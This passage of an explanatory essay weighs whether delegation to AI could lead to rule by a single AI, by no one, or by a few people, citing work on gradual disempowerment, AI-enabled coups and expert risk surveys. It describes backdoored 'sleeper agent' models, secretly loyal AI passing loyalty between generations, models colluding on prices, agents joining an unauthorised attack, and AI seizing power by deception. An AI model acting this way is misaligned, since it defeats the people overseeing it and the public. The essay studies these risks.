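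The paper's best historical comparison is with states that live on oil income and can therefore tax their citizens lightly. Political scientists disagree about whether oil makes governments less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), followed countries over many decades and found no general effect. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that oil did begin to hinder democracy after governments took over oil income from foreign companies in the 1970s. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it remained one. So a government's source of income may matter, but strong institutions can survive a change in it. No country has yet stopped needing workers, soldiers and officials, so we don't know whether strong institutions would survive that too.

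### Owners, voters and loyal assistants

People would still have legal rights in this future. Shareholders already control companies they don't work for, and they could dismiss an AI manager as they dismiss a human one. The economist Robin Hanson made a related argument in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009). He wrote that someone choosing a new country to live in would care more about whether its people obeyed the law than about whether they shared her values. If AI systems needed property law to deal with one another, they might have good reason to respect human property too.

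Kulveit and colleagues answer that AI may work too fast and at too large a scale for owners to supervise. That doesn't defeat the objection, since an owner can judge a company by its dividends without following each decision. A bigger difficulty is that most people own very little. The poorer half of American households holds about 2.5% of the country's household wealth, according to the Federal Reserve. Secure property rights would therefore protect the power of large owners, while everyone else would have to rely on voting for theirs.

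Votes may have less effect than they seem to. The paper describes politicians who ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. Elections would continue, but the winners' authority would be mostly formal. People could still vote for a party that promised to reverse this, but the party could keep its promise only if some officials still knew how to do the work.

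Kulveit and colleagues argue that making each AI loyal to its user is not enough, though it could make people stronger. If everyone had an assistant that pursued only their interests, it could read a new law overnight, explain what they stood to lose and help them organise. But in the example of the two delivery companies, a perfectly loyal AI would advise North to delegate regardless of what South did, and South's AI would give the same advice, so both companies would end up worse off. Loyal assistants also can't give their users equal power, because a landlord still owns the house however well the tenant's AI negotiates.

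But the same assistants could negotiate and monitor an agreement between North and South much more cheaply than managers or lawyers can. In a follow-up essay, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), Kulveit warns against assuming that future AI will solve the problem for us. He is right that this is a hope and not a plan, though it is more realistic if people get good assistants early, while they still have votes and wages to bargain with.

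Another objection is that firms can change their minds about delegating to AI. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business, so companies have their own reasons to keep control. The Swedish payments company Klarna said in 2024 that an AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service staff. A year later its chief executive admitted that cutting costs had lowered quality, and the company began hiring people for the work again.

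Klarna reversed course because the AI did the job worse and customers complained. Gradual disempowerment concerns the opposite case, in which AI does the job better and the harm falls on people who aren't the firm's customers. A firm that went back to human managers in that case would pay for a benefit that mostly went to others. The objection is therefore strong today but will be much weaker if AI keeps improving, unless the law makes firms pay for the harm.

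Kulveit and colleagues think it would be hard for people to notice this change and stop it together, because companies and governments that gain from AI would use their influence to resist, and growing prosperity would hide the change. They propose tracking it with measures such as the share of large companies' decisions that AI makes and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. Employers' surveys do not yet collect any such data.

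### Four ways it could end

Even if the argument is right, it leaves open who or what would have control afterwards. The table shows four possibilities.

| Outcome | Who makes the main decisions | Who could overrule them |
|---|---|---|
| People stay in control | AI managers, within aims that people set | Owners, voters, officials and courts |
| Nobody is in control | Many AI systems with different aims | No person or body, though the systems limit one another |
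| A few people rule through AI | A small group whose AI systems obey it | Nobody outside the group |
| A single AI is in control | One AI, or many copies that pursue the same goal | Nobody |

Only the single AI meets the test for an AI in charge. Either it or the small group could be what Bostrom calls a singleton, because either could prevent any challenge to its position. Outcomes could also differ between countries, with a dictator using AI in one while voters controlled it in another.

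Chin and colleagues allow a group to be in control if it has some way of choosing goals together, as a parliament does by voting. The number of computers therefore doesn't determine whether many AI systems count as one. A thousand trading programs that nobody can switch off wouldn't qualify, because none of them chooses what the market as a whole will do. People could be as helpless against those programs as against a dictator, but they would have nobody to petition or overthrow.

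### Where competition stops

Competition between firms can explain why each of them stops overruling its AI, but not why all those AI systems would then serve the same goal. A haulage company adopts AI to win contracts from other haulage companies, so its AI and theirs have opposing instructions. At most, competition by itself leads every board to lose control of its AI, which leaves a market full of AI systems that nobody can correct and no single AI in charge.

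Competition can end with one dominant company. Google, for example, has handled around 90% of the world's web searches for years. If an AI developer's early lead made its next model better still, as Anthropic expects, one company could eventually supply nearly everyone. For that to happen, the leader's advantage would have to keep growing with its size, and governments would have to tolerate a monopoly that powerful.

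Even then the winner would be a company with directors. If the directors still controlled its AI, the outcome would be ordinary commercial power or rule by a few people. A single AI would be in charge only if the company won the race and lost control of its AI. A very capable AI might instead seize power by force or deception, as Yudkowsky and Soares fear. But that could happen even if shops and ministries had delegated very little, so the incentive to use AI managers would not be the main cause.

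### Rule by a few people

Delegation could also make it easier for people to seize power. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine this in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford. The report identifies three ways advanced AI could let a plotter stage a coup without the cooperation of many people, which coups have always required.

A leader could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. A president who already commands the army might do this in the name of efficiency, and later use the systems to ignore a court or cancel an election. Someone could also train AI systems that appear to serve the public but are secretly loyal to him. That loyalty might pass from one model to the next without any engineer noticing once agents do most of an AI company's research, a stage Apollo Research calls Handoff.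 Finally, a small group with sole access to the most capable systems could use them to plan a coup, design weapons or break into other people's computers.

There is some evidence that a secret loyalty is technically possible. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained language models to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert weaknesses when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour, which shows that a hidden instruction can survive such training. But helping with a coup is much harder than writing bad code in a given year, and might require an AI to hide its purpose for years while its tasks changed.

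Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that AI developers and governments make rules against using AI to seize power, train models to follow them, and let outsiders check models for secret loyalties. They also want several parties to have access to the most powerful systems. This conflicts with restricting a dangerous model to a few trusted users, which makes it harder for criminals to misuse but gives those users an advantage over everyone else. Sharing the model among the branches of a government, without releasing it to the public, would reduce the conflict but not remove it.

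In these scenarios the AI does exactly what its master wants. Better methods of making AI obedient would therefore make rule by a single AI less likely but could make a coup easier. Anthropic wants Claude to refuse orders to help with a coup, in an attempt to avoid both outcomes. A coup also depends much less on competition than gradual disempowerment does, because it needs somebody who wants power. Such people are already common, so a coup may be more likely than rule by a single AI.

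### Most institutions relying on one AI

Delegation would put a single AI in charge only if most of the main institutions relied on the same model, or at least the same provider. The market for language models is concentrated, but not to that degree. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm, estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic received 40% of what companies spent on access to language models through programming interfaces, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so it has an interest in the result.

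A standard way to measure concentration is to square each company's percentage share and add the results. These three give 1,600 + 729 + 441, or 2,770, and the remaining companies add little. American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. This market was slightly more concentrated than one with four equal companies, which would score 2,500. A monopoly would score 10,000.

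The leader has also changed. By Menlo's estimates, OpenAI had 50% of this market in 2023 and Anthropic had 12%. Customers were evidently able to switch, and the order may well have changed again since 2025. Many companies use several models at once. In a 2025 survey by Andreessen Horowitz, another investor in AI companies, 37% of 100 technology chiefs said they used five or more.

Spending is a poor measure of authority. A company that pays Anthropic a million dollars to write code may delegate less power than one that pays a thousand to screen job applicants. These figures also exclude courts, armies and central banks, whose choice of AI depends on national politics as much as on price. The Chinese and American governments are very unlikely to entrust their armed forces to the same provider, and this may be the strongest practical barrier to a single AI ruler.

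### Copies that act together

Even if one provider served every customer in the world, that alone would not put one AI in charge. The provider's model would run as millions of copies with different instructions. In a lawsuit, one copy might write the claim and another the defence. To rule, the copies would have to put a shared goal ahead of what their users wanted.

Copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes, and so do different models. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same provider had more similar errors, but the most accurate models also made similar errors, even when they came from different companies. These shared errors are a danger if banks use the models to approve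 loans, but they aren't coordination, because similar systems can respond the same way to the same input without acting together.

AI agents can also cooperate without being told to. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had language models set prices in a simulated market, and the models soon charged more than competition would normally allow. But each model was still setting prices to increase its own firm's profit. That kind of cooperation ends when breaking the agreement becomes more profitable, as happened in Andon Labs' vending competition.

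The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is more worrying, because it showed that agents from one developer could take part in something nobody had authorised. Governing would be much harder than attacking one company. According to Chin and colleagues, anything in control must be able to choose and revise its goals. It must also repeatedly observe what is happening, decide what to do and act. It needs enough capacity to deal with obstacles, and its parts must not work against one another. A copy that runs a hospital's rota and a copy that approves a bank's loans normally have no shared memory and no way to exchange plans.

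A common controller for many firms, like the one in Pinter's model, would already have solved this problem. Providers don't run their customers' agents that way today, but they train the model and can update it for everyone at once, so they are technically able to push many copies in one direction. People at the company hold that power as long as they control the training, so it is more immediately useful for a coup by those people than for rule by an AI.

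### Delegation that nobody can undo

People would also have to be unable to take back the decisions they had delegated. Many organisations can rely on one company without losing that ability or being ruled by the company. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals around the world. Technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand, but they knew how, and most organisations recovered within days.

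Recovery would be harder if people had forgotten how to do the work, and there is some evidence that forgetting can start quickly. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. Their 2025 paper in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* compared examinations done without the AI before and after the centres introduced it. The share in which doctors found at least one growth that could become cancer fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

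The study wasn't a randomised trial, so other changes may explain some of the fall. The doctors could also still do the examination, though less well. But they had been using AI for only months, and they had all learned to work without it. A doctor who trained with AI from the beginning might have much less skill to fall back on. Catalini and colleagues worry that the same could happen to the experts who check AI's work.

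A society can protect itself against this more easily than against many other effects of AI. Airlines make pilots practise landing by hand, and a government could require banks or power companies to run without AI for one day a year. These exercises cost money, so a firm would have little reason to hold them unless its rivals had to as well. They would also show how much real authority people had lost, which no existing survey can do.

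If one provider drove out all the others, its customers couldn't switch, and if they had also dismissed their experts, they couldn't do the work themselves. Complete dependence would make an AI hard to remove, but it would not give the AI a goal of its own or make its copies act together.

### What 272 experts expect

No survey seems to have asked experts how likely each of the four outcomes is. The closest large study is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The researchers recruited 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds, held between September and November 2025.

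The experts considered 24 kinds of risk over the five years to 2030. For each risk they knew well, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this twice, once assuming that governments and companies would take no new measures against AI risks and once assuming they would take practical, affordable ones. The five risks below had the highest average severity without new measures.

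| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Concentration of power and unfair distribution of benefits | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

Two other risks on the list are closer to AI rule. "Loss of human agency and autonomy" covers people delegating key decisions to AI, or AI making decisions that reduce human control. "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values" covers misalignment. Neither is among the top five for severity, or among the five that experts most often chose when asked to name their three greatest concerns. The most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%) and concentration of power (23.5%). Relying too heavily on AI ranked eighth among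 concerns but 20th for severity.

The result for AI pursuing its own goals is less reassuring than its place outside the top five suggests. The experts gave it a 9% chance of causing a catastrophe if governments and companies took practical measures, and about 17% if they didn't. The 17% is higher than the 12.8% for false information, even though false information had a higher average severity, so the experts must have given AI's own goals more weight at both the milder levels and the catastrophic one. Their comments fit this pattern, since some doubted that AI systems have goals of their own, while others feared a rapid disaster. The ratings for dangerous capabilities probably reflect some of the same fear, because that category's definition includes harm from misaligned AI.

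In this study, a "catastrophe" could be more than a million deaths, a financial loss above $100 billion or a worldwide collapse of democracy. An AI pursuing its own goals could cause that much financial loss with one cyberattack, without governing anybody. "Concentration of power" is also broad, since it includes an unfair division of AI's profits as well as anything like a coup. So the experts' greater concern about this risk doesn't mean they expect a small group to take over.

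The separate estimates can't be combined into an overall chance of disaster either. GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports that the researchers warned against this because the categories overlap. For example, a single AI-assisted attack during a race between two governments could count under three of the five headings, so adding the table's chances of catastrophe, which total about 90%, may count the same catastrophe more than once.

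Saeri and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Experts on a danger tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than good general forecasters do, and people who worry about AI may be more likely to answer such a survey. Misalignment and concentration of power are also among the risks where the experts disagreed most about the chance of catastrophe, because there are no past cases to estimate it from. Experts can clear up misunderstandings by reading one another's reasons, but they would still have no past cases to use.

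The study is better evidence about priorities. Informed people who had time to compare 24 risks rated competition between developers among the most severe, which is a reason to take the incentives to delegate seriously. They gave less weight to the loss of human agency, but they were looking only five years ahead. Gradual disempowerment could take much longer, so a low rating for the period before 2030 is weak evidence against it. The high rating for concentration of power doesn't confirm the theory either, because Saeri and colleagues cite Kulveit's paper to help explain why that risk persists.

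Forecasters could say more if they were asked questions that can be checked, such as what share of large companies will let AI dismiss staff without human approval in 2030, or whether one provider will supply AI to most of the world's finance ministries by then. Their answers would still be opinions, but they could be compared with what had happened by the end of 2030.
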